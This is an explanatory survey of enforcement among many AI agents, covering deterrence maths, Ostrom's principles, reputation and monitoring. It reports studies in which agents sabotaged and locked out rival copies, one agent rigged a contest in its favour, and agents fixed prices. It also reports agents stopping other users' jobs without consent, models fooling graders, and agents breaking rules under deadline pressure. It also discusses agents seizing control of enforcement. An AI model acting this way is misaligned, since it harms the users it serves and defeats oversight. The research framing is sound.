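# Monitoring and sanctions for keeping power stable among many capable AI agents

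## Why many capable agents need enforcement, and what stability means

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions over many steps, usually on behalf of someone. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and gives it that goal. Several agents that act in the same place and affect one another's results form a multi-agent system. If they have different operators, nobody controls all of them. Such systems already exist. In *Project Deal*, a market that the AI company Anthropic ran in its own Slack workspace, agents acting for different people posted goods for sale, made offers and closed deals with one another, and no human stepped in after trading began.

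Human societies manage shared markets and resources through institutions, which are lasting arrangements of rules and roles, including who watches, who judges and who penalises. Monitoring means gathering evidence about what agents did and whether it broke a norm, which is a shared rule, written or unwritten, about how agents should act. A sanction is a loss that an agent or its operator suffers for a breach. Enforcement combines monitoring and sanctions. Among capable agents, it is meant to stop any of them from gaining by breaking the rules or from using its power over the rest. Power here means the ability to take resources, block others or change the rules against their will.

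Even well-behaved agents may need monitoring and sanctions. Most safety research concerns alignment, the problem of making an individual AI system act according to the values and preferences of the person it serves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that alignment is not enough, because agents that faithfully serve different people inherit those people's disagreements, and even aligned agents with very similar goals can cause a disaster together.

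They sort the failures into three kinds. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions. In one of their experiments, one model was trained on American driving conventions, which require drivers to pull right for an ambulance, and another was trained to pull left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained models, although each followed its own rule correctly. Conflict occurs when agents with different but overlapping goals reach an outcome that could be improved for some without making the others worse off. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as price fixing among sellers. In a pricing game in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on price floors by the third round.

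Seven conditions make such failures more likely, on the same account:

- private information
- network effects, where a small change in who connects to whom alters the whole group
- selection pressures in training and in the market
- feedback between systems that adapt to one another
- difficulty in making believable commitments
- goals or abilities that appear only at the level of the group
- new openings for attack

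Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that safe agents often do not make a safe group, because the group may lack its members' safety properties and may have dangerous capabilities that none of them has.

Enforcement matters where an agent does better for itself by departing from what is good for the group, but not every bad joint result arises that way. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. Adding one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip made the agents crowd one road and leave the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, and any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. No agent gained from the jam or broke a norm, so better information would do more than a fine.

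### A public goods game in numbers

The standard model of that situation is the public goods game, an experiment in which giving to a common pot helps the group but costs the giver. For example, four players each start with 20 tokens and decide whether to put them in the pot or keep them. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and shares it equally among all four, whatever each put in.

| Who gives | Each giver earns | Each non-giver earns | Group total |
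|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| One | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| Nobody | – | 20 | 80 |

If all four agents contribute their 20 tokens, the pot of 80 grows to 128 and each agent gets 32. If one agent free rides, benefiting from the others' contributions without making its own, the other three's 60 tokens grow to 96, which is split equally among all four. The free rider ends with 44 tokens, including the 20 it kept, while the others end with 24 each.

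Each token put in the pot becomes 1.6 tokens, split equally among the four players. The giver gets back 0.4 and so loses 0.6, while the group as a whole gains 0.6. Keeping all 20 tokens therefore leaves a player 12 tokens better off than giving them, whatever the others do. All four players can work this out, and if they all keep their tokens, they end up with 20 each instead of 32. The same conflict between individual and group interest exists for any multiplier above 1 and below the number of players.

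A guaranteed penalty of more than 12 tokens would remove the temptation. But someone has to impose it, and if that is costly, agents are tempted to contribute and leave the punishing to others. An agent that does this is called a second-order free rider, and the behavior is familiar from experiments in which players pay to fine one another.

A common-pool resource is a shared stock, such as a fishery, that collapses if its users together take too much. Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which language models fished a lake, grazed a pasture or managed pollution together. The best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. Newer models still have this problem. In *CoopEval* (2026), which tests language models on several such dilemmas, recent models consistently took the selfish option in one-off games, whether or not they reasoned at length first.

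### Three tests of stability

From here on, we call a system of agents stable if no agent or group gains by breaking the rules, no agent or group can take control of enforcement, and order returns after a disturbance.

The first can be a direct comparison, in which an experimenter replaces one rule-abiding agent with a rule-breaker and holds the others fixed. The experimenter then takes the rule-breaker's earnings after penalties and subtracts what it would have earned by complying. In the game above, without sanctions, the difference is plus 12; for the system to be stable, it must be zero or less. Game theorists call a situation in which no single player gains by switching strategies a Nash equilibrium. The test must also cover pairs and larger groups, because agents may profit from breaking a rule together even if none would profit from breaking it alone.

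In a tougher version, the models that earn more make up a growing share of the population, much as users might copy agents that do well. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes how *CoopEval* tested six models this way, scoring them on a scale where 0 is the result if everyone acts selfishly and 1 is the cooperative result. With no mechanism in place, the score fell from 0.072 to 0.021 because GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, died out. With contracts, under which agents pay one another depending on what they do, the score rose from 0.801 to 0.999.

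The team proved that contracts, a mediator, repeated play and reputation can all sustain cooperation in these games. Theory alone would not have predicted the ranking, though, because agents can fail to find an equilibrium that exists. The two versions of reputation scored only 0.321 and 0.227 before selection.

Capture is harder to measure because it requires an enforcer worth capturing. One approach is to give a rule-breaker some means of influence and see how much enforcement weakens. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) does this in a group where one member persistently free-rides while offering to pay the leader. Comparing cooperation and total welfare with and without such payments measures the effect of the bribes. A full test would also let agents try to take over the enforcer's role or rewrite the rule that binds them.

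To measure recovery, an experimenter disrupts a working system, for example by adding free riders or removing a monitor, and records whether contributions return and how long that takes. *When Transparency Backfires* cites one earlier study in which language-model agents did not develop norms strong enough to survive an influx of free riders. Human institutions are judged over a much longer period. The Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles* calls an institution robust if it makes the resource more likely to last and people keep complying with its rules across generations.

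A system can pass all three tests and still be bad. A well-run price cartel is stable by its own rules, but its customers pay higher prices. Stability is desirable only when the rules are good, so anyone measuring it has to state which rules they mean and whom those rules harm.

### What agents do without an arbiter

Anthropic tested what happens when agents have incompatible goals and no institution to resolve the conflict. In each episode, three copies of the same Claude model worked on the same server software, written in Python. Each copy was told to rewrite it in a different programming language from the others, and none knew at first that the others existed. Episodes lasted up to four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 per model.

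All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage the rival versions while protecting their own. Anthropic classified the ending as force if one agent locked the others out, passivity if all but one refused to go on, and truce if all agreed on a resolution, such as standing down and asking a human to decide. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

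Some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 reached a truce only after one agent had shut the others out and then reversed the lockout, so the results do not show steady progress towards peaceful agents. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action faster. Time to settlement is a usable measure of recovery if evaluators also record the kind of settlement, because an agent can end the conflict at once by locking the others out, which is the seizure of control that the second test is meant to catch.

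In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents reached a truce by holding a performance contest between the languages, and the losers conceded, abandoning what their users had asked for. The agent working in Rust looked for a measure that would seem neutral and that Rust would probably win. All the agents in an episode were copies of one model, which may have made agreement easier than it would be among agents built on different models.

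In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied situations milder than open conflict, in which users' requests compete for a shared resource but leave room for sensible compromise. They built 77 scenarios in four settings (a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic calendar, and group orders or bookings) and ran up to five recent models in each. They compared a coordinator, one agent serving every user, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The teams did worse in every setting, even when their members could talk to each other. On the shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for a single Opus 5 coordinator. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

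Much of the loss came from agents that did too little. As teams on the computing budget grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, one user's special request reached the agent placing the order in at least 94% of cases, but the agent had the message in view when it committed to the order in only 47–67% of cases. Fines don't solve the problem of unread messages, but a technical check that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages helped. With the check, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 episodes succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without it.

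Other behaviour looked more like an offence. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it, so a norm against it can lower the total score even though it protects each user.

A coordinator avoids most of these troubles and may be the simplest answer where all users will trust one agent with their requests. Paliskara and colleagues also found that adding a team lead helped with the computing budget and the merge queue, though limiting checkout to a lead did not help with the group orders. They caution that shared workspaces that form on their own may have no lead. Competing firms also have an obvious reason not to hand their business to a common agent.

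### The main human model

People have faced this problem with fisheries, forests and irrigation canals for centuries. As the political scientist Elinor Ostrom recounts in *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin held in 1968 that the users of such resources were trapped in overuse and that solutions had to come from outside. Ostrom's own research turned up many communities that had governed a shared resource themselves for generations. Her 1990 book *Governing the Commons* drew eight principles from them, which a later table, *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, sets out. In plain words:

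1. Everyone knows where the resource begins and ends and who may use it.
2. What users may take fits local conditions and matches what they must put in.
3. Most of those who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors check both the resource and its users, and they answer to the users or are users themselves.
5. Penalties depend on the seriousness and context of the offence, and come from other users or from officials who answer to them.
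6. Disputes go to a quick, cheap, local forum.
7. Outside authorities do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, layers of organisation share the work, with small units inside bigger ones.

Only two of the eight principles concern monitoring and sanctions. The others cover who belongs to the group, who makes decisions and how members handle disputes. Without them, a penalty may seem arbitrary to the person who receives it.

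*A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management* (2010) covers 91 studies and finds the principles "well supported empirically". Most such evidence compares communities that lasted with communities that did not, so it cannot show that adopting a principle would rescue a failing community. Researchers have since run field experiments on monitoring.

These principles may not carry over to software. A fisherman caught cheating has to go on living in the village, but Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, points out that operators can copy agents, replace them or run them under changing identities, which weakens reputation and makes sanctions harder to apply. Törnberg would therefore tie accountability to identifiable human or organisational operators, and treats every principle taken from human institutions as a hypothesis to test on matched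 populations of agents.

### Institutions or better agents

Researchers disagree about the main remedy. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue for institutions in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. They want safety researchers to evaluate the "model-in-institution", since the same aligned models may do well under one set of rules and cause harm under another. They focus on sanctions because sanctions give rules consequences, but they do not ask for more punishment. They think a sanction works only alongside arrangements that make it understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) go further in *Institutional AI*. They doubt that training can guarantee good conduct once a capable model has formed its own goals, and would change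 the payoffs until compliance is each agent's best choice. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) warns that participants adapt to any incentive scheme, and that institutions then either update or stop working.

The other camp would build agents that care about more than their own operator's task. Davidson and MacAskill (2026), in *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, compare such an agent to a lorry driver who stops to help at a crash even though it delays the delivery. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026), which shares authors with the ICML paper, makes the formal case. In its main example, two firms send agents to build software together. A contract can forbid the agents from contributing nothing, but it cannot forbid half-hearted work if nobody can observe effort, so selfish agents will work half-heartedly.

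In Huang and colleagues' model, a prosocial agent maximises its own payoff plus λ times the payoff of the whole group. In the public goods game above, giving a token lowers the agent's own payoff by 0.6 and raises the group total by 0.6, so the agent gives whenever λ is greater than 1. They estimated λ from the choices of five models in simple two-player games. The estimate was at or near zero for four of them, including GPT-5.4 at 0.11. Only GPT-4o was clearly prosocial, with λ at 4.1 or more.

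Huang and colleagues also prove that a contract cannot close the gap between selfish play and the best outcome if it must apply one rule to situations that call for different actions. The proof is short because it assumes much of the conclusion, namely that under every available contract there are some situations in which the best joint action is not an equilibrium for selfish agents. They accept that the result fails if contracts can cover everything that matters, or if payments conditional on the right outcome have no limit.

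The experiments fit the theory. In a prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort, selfish agents under an automatically enforced contract reached 39% of the best joint result on average, while prosocial agents reached nearly 100%. When effort was removed from the game, the gap shrank to 16 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. However, the prosocial agents were prompted to maximise the group's result, so their success is weak evidence that training could instil a lasting prosocial disposition.

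How far training agents to be prosocial can replace enforcement depends on who can join the system. Huang and colleagues concede that a single selfish agent can bring a prosocial group down, and suggest that agents might inspect one another's code for the prosocial element before working together, which is itself a form of monitoring. Tewolde adds that an open system cannot assume that every participant has the same moral instructions, or that an instruction to sacrifice one's own payoff will survive stronger pressure to perform. Training could do much of the work of enforcement if one company supplies and checks every agent. But if anyone can bring an agent, the rules have to hold against the worst of them, and good dispositions help mainly with behavior that enforcement cannot detect.

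Experiments can help show whether an agent cooperates because doing so serves its own ends or because it values others. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) draws this distinction and proposes varying the conditions that make cooperation worthwhile, such as repeated meetings, reputation and channels for communication. If cooperation stops when the incentive is removed, it depended on the incentive. Anthropic's truces have not been tested this way. The Mythos 5 agents may have given weight to what the other users wanted, or they may have worked out that four hours of mutual sabotage would leave every job unfinished.

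## How likely and how large a penalty must be

The penalty that would stop the free rider in the public goods game had to be guaranteed. In practice, monitors miss breaches and sometimes accuse agents that kept the rules. The standard way to allow for these errors comes from the economist Gary Becker. His *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) assumes that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the person could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. Offenders in this model need not have unusual motives, because they face different benefits and costs from other people.

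### The deterrence condition

Suppose a breach gains an agent g, compared with complying. With chance p, monitors detect the breach and impose a penalty that costs the agent S. On average the breach is then worth g − pS, so it does not pay if

pS ≥ g.

With a gain of 10 and a one-in-four chance of detection, the penalty has to be at least 40.

Now suppose monitors also penalise compliant agents by mistake, with chance q. Complying is no longer free, because it costs qS on average. The agent compares −qS with g − pS, and complying is at least as good if

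(p − q)S ≥ g.

With q = 0.05, the required penalty rises from 40 to 50. The penalty deters only to the extent that p exceeds q, because an agent that expects the same punishment whatever it does has no reason to behave. The next table keeps the gain at 10.

| Chance of a penalty after a breach | Penalty needed, no false accusations | Penalty needed, q = 0.05 | Average loss to a compliant agent, q = 0.05 |
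|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 | 22 | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 40 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 200 | 10 |
| 0.06 | 167 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 200 | no penalty is enough | – |

False accusations hardly matter when detection is good but become the main problem when it is poor. At a detection rate of 0.10, a compliant agent loses an average of 10 to false accusations, as much as it would have gained by cheating. It will leave unless taking part is worth more than that.

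### Certainty against severity

In Becker's model, if offenders are indifferent to risk, deterrence depends only on the expected penalty, pS. A one-in-ten chance of losing 100 deters exactly as much as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10,000. Detection uses up police and court time, while a fine merely transfers money, so the cheapest policy is to catch very few offenders and impose ruinous fines on them. Becker notes that English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries tended to combine harsh punishments with low conviction rates.

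The human evidence points the other way. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of what follows, and picks out five studies as convincing:

- In a randomised trial, the threat of imminent jail, even for a short time, made people much more likely to pay overdue court fines.
- California's "three strikes" law, which threatened 25 years or more for a third serious felony, cut arrests by about 20% among people with two strikes. Its cost probably far exceeded the benefit.
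- Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect.
- Offending in Florida barely changed at 18, when young people move to the much harsher adult courts.
- A national survey of young men found that they saw a higher risk of jail once they reached adult age, but it found no convincing change in how much crime they reported committing.

Nagin reads these results as diminishing returns, where lengthening a short prison sentence has some effect but lengthening a long one has little or none. The penalty must still be unpleasant. The fine-payment trial worked because jail was both unpleasant and likely. Many older studies could not separate deterrence from the effect of keeping offenders in prison, or the effect of punishment on crime from the effect of crime on punishment. A review from the research company NSI (2024) ranks likelihood as the most important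 factor in deterrence, followed by speed and then severity, but adds that people's estimates of risk do not always affect how often they break rules.

Whether the certainty of punishment would deter AI agents more than its severity depends on why it does so in people. In Becker's model, certainty can have the stronger effect only if offenders like risk. Nagin suggests that arrest itself brings disgrace and the loss of friends or work, whatever the sentence. If Nagin is right, certainty would lose some of its advantage among AI agents, which lack such social ties, unless a reputation system imposed a similar loss.

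One experiment does find the same ranking in machines, though probably for another reason. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models against an automatic grader that they could fool into giving undeserved marks. In random audits, the researchers compared the grader's mark with a more reliable one and fined the model for any excess. They varied the audit rate and adjusted the fine to keep pS constant. When the rate rose from 2% to 20%, the model's answers won about 4 percentage points more of their comparisons. Rare audits with severe fines were barely better than no audits.

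A model in training learns from the penalties it actually receives, and at a 2% audit rate it receives few. But each audit in this set-up also replaced the inflated mark with the reliable one, so more audits removed more undeserved reward even when the expected fine was the same. That correction may explain part of the effect.

Large penalties also work only if someone keeps checking. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a solver that may cheat and an auditor whose payoff falls with each check and rises with each catch. If cheating gains the solver 10 and getting caught carries a penalty of 40, the auditor checks 25% of the time in equilibrium, which leaves the solver indifferent between cheating and not cheating. Doubling the penalty to 80 halves the checking to 12.5%. The rate of cheating doesn't change, because it depends on the auditor's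 payoffs and has to be just high enough to make checking worthwhile.

That equilibrium is unstable when both sides learn gradually. Agarwal and colleagues therefore kept adjusting both sides' rewards during training, which cut false answers on programming tests by up to 52%. An institution could also avoid the problem by fixing its audit rate in advance and paying for audits that find nothing.

### Telling agents about a fine

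Once trained, an agent can respond to a penalty only if it learns that the penalty exists, usually through its prompt. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), Okamoto, Erol and Erol had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required the supplier to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so a breach saved $2,400. The models read a description of the enforcement in words, to which the researchers assigned rough probabilities for their own analysis.

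| Enforcement described to the model | Fine | Approximate expected fine | Does a breach pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | – | – | yes |
| Audit "unlikely but possible" | $2,400 | $480 | yes |
| Audit "possible" | $4,800 | $2,400 | break-even |
| Audit "likely" | $7,200 | $5,760 | no |

When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time, although on the deterrence condition alone every model should have bought the cheap toner. Adding the small, unlikely fine lowered compliance in seven models. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% with that fine, but was 100% with the large, likely one. Five models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash, complied every time with or without the small fine.

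Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of day-care centres, where a fine for late collection made more parents late, apparently because they treated it as a price. They suggest leaving penalty figures out of the prompts of models that react this way. That would be hard to maintain among agents that can look up the rules themselves.

Another reading is that the word "unlikely" lowered compliance by implying that nobody took the rule seriously. The experiment cannot separate the effect of likelihood from that of size, because each step up raised both. One result suggests that likelihood matters more. When the prompt added that another company's agent had received a fine, Grok 4.1 Fast went from 8% compliance to 92%, with the small fine unchanged. Nobody actually fined these agents, though, so the study measures how models respond to a description of enforcement. A deadline mattered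 more than the likelihood or size of the fine. Under the small fine, with the rule phrased as information, an urgent request reduced compliance to 9% or below in all twelve models.

### Exclusion as a penalty

Fines need something to collect, and some agents have nothing to lose. A group can instead refuse to deal with an offender again. To compare that loss with an immediate gain, economists use a discount factor, d, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit received next period. It is lower if the agent is impatient or if the dealings may end soon. If membership is worth v per period, permanent exclusion costs

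dv + d²v + d³v + … = dv/(1 − d),

and the expected loss from a breach is p times that.

With d = 0.9 and v = 2, an excluded agent loses 18, which is enough to deter cheating for a gain of 10 if detection is certain. At a detection rate of 0.25, the expected loss is only 4.5. The rate would have to reach 0.56 to deter cheating. The threat of exclusion is also weaker if the offender can join another group on similar terms, since v is only what membership adds to the next best option.

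Repeated dealings can support cooperation without an outside enforcer. The usual conditions, according to *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), are that players care enough about later rounds and do not know which round is the last. If they knew, nothing would deter cheating in the last round, so nobody would have a reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

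Exclusion at the first offence is harsh on honest mistakes. Ostrom's fifth principle asks for penalties that fit the offence, and *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) gives an example using a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs in years of jail. Defecting saves a player one year, whatever the other does. Each defection carries a penalty of λ times the player's number of earlier defections. With λ = 0.6, the first defection adds nothing, the second adds 0.6 years and the third adds 1.2, which is more than the year saved by defecting. The count can also fade over time, so that old defections stop mattering. Such a schedule suits small breaches that an agent might repeat, but it does not deter an agent that needs to offend only once.

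### Punishing on unreliable evidence

Often nobody can see who broke a rule, or whether anyone did. A fish stock may shrink because someone overfished or because the winter was hard. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyzes how this uncertainty affects repeated cooperation, using the example of a cartel.

Firms agree to hold back output to keep the price up, but each sees only the market price, which also falls when demand is weak. They agree that if the price drops below a trigger level, all of them will produce at the ordinary competitive level for a fixed time and then return to the agreement. A firm that secretly produces more earns more now but makes the price more likely to fall below the trigger. If the terms are set well, that added risk cancels the gain, and no firm cheats.

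The penalties occur even when every firm complies, because demand sometimes drops and lowers the price. Every firm knows that the others complied, but they must still punish the low price. If they didn't, each firm could safely overproduce from then on.

In Green and Porter's numerical example, the chance of a false trigger is 2.5% a week and a punishment lasts ten weeks, so the firms cooperate for 40 weeks on average and then punish each other for ten. If the cartel adds 2 to a firm's profit in each cooperative week, the average gain over all weeks is 1.6. If overproducing raised the weekly chance of a trigger to 10%, cooperation would last only ten weeks on average and half of all weeks would be punishment. A firm that overproduced would then need an extra 1.2 in profit in every cooperative week to break even.

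Punishments also have to end. If the firms never forgave, their cooperation would have only about a 27% chance of lasting a year, and it would eventually fail even if nobody cheated. A shorter punishment wastes less but deters less. Ending a punishment may also be harder in practice than in the model, where all the firms resume cooperating on the agreed date. According to *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, earlier experiments found that trust is difficult to restore after a betrayal, both among language models and among people.

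The firms in Green and Porter's model punish everyone because they cannot identify the cheater. If AI agents' actions were reliably logged, the agents could penalize only the offender, and each mistaken penalty would do less harm.

### Gains too large to deter

In the exclusion example, the largest penalty the group could threaten was 18. An agent that gains 1,000 from a single breach would still benefit overall, even if detection were certain. Exclusion alone could match that gain only if membership were worth about 111 per period instead of 2, or if the discount factor were above 0.998 instead of 0.9.

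An agent would make a one-off gain of that size by seizing lasting control of a market, a shared codebase or the enforcement system itself, because the gain includes everything it can take in every later period. The penalty applies only to failed attempts, since an agent that succeeds no longer needs the others' goodwill and nobody can sanction it.

If an agent gains G when an attempt succeeds, with chance s, and loses S when it fails, the attempt has no expected gain if (1 − s)S ≥ sG. With G = 1,000, and exclusion as the only penalty at a loss of 18, the agent is deterred only if its chance of success is below about 1.8%. A penalty of 1,000 would deter attempts with up to an even chance of success, but the agent or its operator would need to have 1,000 to lose. Against a breach of this kind, making success unlikely or keeping any one agent from controlling too much is more effective than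 raising the penalty.

### What the calculation assumes about an agent

These calculations all assume that the agent weighs future losses against present gains. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested this assumption in repeated prisoner's dilemmas by telling models the chance that the game would end after each round. A model that cheated a cooperative partner gained 2 points at once. If the partner then never cooperated again, the model lost 2 points in every later round, so the exclusion formula applies directly.

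| Chance of ending after each round | Future loss from cheating | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 6 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.67 | 2% | 96% |

As the theory predicts, Gemini cooperated only when the future loss exceeded 2. The OpenAI model cooperated more when the future loss was smallest, and selection eliminated it from that tournament. Its cooperation did not depend on a threat, so a larger threat could not have increased it much. Each tournament ran only once, and both models are old. The newer models in *CoopEval* seem more like Gemini, since they mostly chose the selfish option in one-off games.

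The agent must also know about penalties. An agent that starts each session with no record of the last cannot learn from a fine unless someone writes it into the prompt, trains the model on it, or charges the fine to an operator who then changes the instructions. Even an agent that can read its own record may ignore it. In *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), most sanctioned agents soon offended again. Punishment often fails to reform people too. The US National Institute of Justice reports no evidence that harsher prison conditions make the people who experience them less likely to reoffend.

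Exclusion deters an agent only if it expects to be around later. If its operator will delete it when the task is done, its own discount factor is zero and it loses nothing by being excluded. The operator may still have years of business to lose, but this can restrain the agent only if the operator has made protecting the business part of the agent's goal.

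## Monitoring: who watches, and what they can see

The chance of detection, which the deterrence condition takes as given, depends on what the system records, who can read the records and who has a reason to read them. A marketplace could log every message its agents exchange and give its staff full access to the logs, but still detect no violations because no one is assigned to read them.

### Public and private monitoring

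*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022), a survey of the game theory, calls monitoring public when all players receive the same signal about what happened, and private when they do not. A public signal can still be a poor one. In Green and Porter's cartel model, every firm sees the market price but cannot tell from it who overproduced.

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, sell data to one another. A expects about ten more deals with B and ten with C, each worth 1 to A. A can gain 15 now by selling B a worthless file.

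- If all three agents can see the sale, B and C both stop dealing with A. A loses 20, so cheating does not pay.
- If only A and B can see it, C carries on as before. A loses 10 and comes out 5 ahead.

B could tell C, but C would have only B's word for it, and B might be lying to hurt a competitor. Reporting also takes effort and brings B no obvious benefit. This is normal in large groups, where each member sees its own dealings well but knows little about anyone else's.

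### Enforcing a norm among strangers

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) describes two mechanisms, contagion and labels, that can sustain cooperation in a community whose members see little.

Contagion needs almost no information. In each round, players meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. They do not recognise their partners and learn only what happens in their own games. Everyone starts by cooperating, but a player who meets a defector defects from then on. If one player cheats, its victim defects against later partners, those partners defect against others, and eventually the cheat's own partners defect too. If players care enough about later rounds, the fear of starting this keeps them all cooperating, without anyone needing to identify cheats.

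The number of defectors can at most double each round, so defection needs at least ten rounds to reach 1,000 players and at least 20 to reach a million. That is fast enough to deter very patient players even in a large group. For any given degree of patience, though, the punishment comes too late to deter defection once the group is large enough.

Victims must also be willing to pass the punishment on, and a patient victim may prefer to keep cooperating for a while to slow the collapse. In 1994 the economist Glenn Ellison addressed this by making the punishment milder, for example by letting cooperation restart now and then on a signal that everyone sees. With milder punishment, cooperation can also survive mistakes that would otherwise end it for good, but only if mistakes are rare across the whole group, which is hard to achieve in a group of a million.

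A few players who always defect do more damage. Wolitzky and Takuo Sugaya proved that if each player has even a tiny fixed chance of being such a player, average payoffs in a large enough population fall almost to what they would be if everyone defected, however patient the rest are. One more defector hardly changes what anyone else experiences, so an ordinary player can start defecting with almost no consequences. Any open market for agents will contain some that always cheat, through bad design or on purpose, so contagion is a poor way to sustain cooperation there.

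Recognising partners helps if the same pairs meet often, because the two players can then police each other. It helps much less in a large group where any two players seldom meet. Each player learns only whether its partner cooperated that round, and keeping track of everyone takes roughly as many such facts as there are players. Gossip can supply the missing information. If partners first tell each other what they think of everyone else, each meeting conveys more information as the group grows, and cooperation becomes possible again under fairly mild conditions. Software agents could exchange these opinions in milliseconds.

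A label is a visible mark of a member's standing, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, that the community updates by a fixed rule. Kandori proved that a community with labels can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome. Each player needs to read only its current partner's label.

If the label lists only a member's own defections, a member that defects against a known cheat gets the same mark as the cheat, so punishing hurts its reputation as much as offending. Wolitzky reports that labels of this kind leave constant defection as the only strict equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma where the gain from defecting is larger against a cooperator than against another defector. In a strict equilibrium, every player would lose by deviating.

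One remedy is to record what both sides did. In a simple version, members keep a good label as long as every one of their deals ended with both sides cooperating or both defecting. They cooperate with partners who have good labels and defect against the rest, who defect too, so punishing leaves the punisher's label intact. But a member that cooperates and is cheated also loses its good label, because its record looks the same as that of a member that cooperated with a known offender. A label that also noted the partner's standing at the time would distinguish the two cases.

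The other remedy is to punish an agent by refusing to deal with it. A refusal does not look like cheating, so even the simple label works much better. This is a reason to exclude agents rather than retaliate against them, provided that an excluded agent cannot return under a new name.

### Villages and online markets

The field evidence Wolitzky reviews suggests that sanctions depend on who shares information with whom. Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty studied schools and wells in rural western Kenya, where they could read the minutes of school committee meetings. In more ethnically diverse areas, committees put less pressure on parents who were behind with their fees, primary schools had less money, and wells were in worse repair. Miguel and Gugerty argue that this is because people know one another's business and depend on one another within ethnic groups but not across them.

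Diverse areas may differ in other ways, and people might care more about their own group. Laboratory experiments in Kampala, Uganda, tested the second possibility by having participants divide money between themselves and a recipient. Participants were equally generous to their own group and to others when the recipient could not see who was giving, but gave their own group substantially more when the recipient could. They apparently favored their own group because they were visible to people who might later punish them, not because they cared more about its members.

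Online markets have to work without such ties. They depend on customers bothering to leave honest ratings, which are labels in Kandori's sense. On eBay, buyers and sellers used to rate each other. In data from 2006 and 2007, sellers disproportionately posted their ratings just after the buyer's, especially when both were negative. A cheated buyer had a reason to keep quiet, because the seller could retaliate. In 2008 eBay changed the system so that only sellers received ratings. Agents that report on one another would face the same problem wherever the accused can identify the witness and retaliate.

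### Records that agents leave

Software agents are in one respect easier to watch than villagers, because the systems they run on can record what they do.

| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log | Actions, use of tools, tasks handed to other agents | Anything done outside the logged system |
| Message trace | What agents told one another | Private channels, and coordination without messages |
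| Signed record | Which operator vouches for an entry | Whether the entry is true |

Monitors need more than one kind of evidence. *Colosseum* (2026), which audits groups of language-model agents for collusion, compares what the agents discuss with what they do and finds that neither alone reveals every form of collusion. Agents may talk about a scheme and never carry it out, or carry one out without discussing it.

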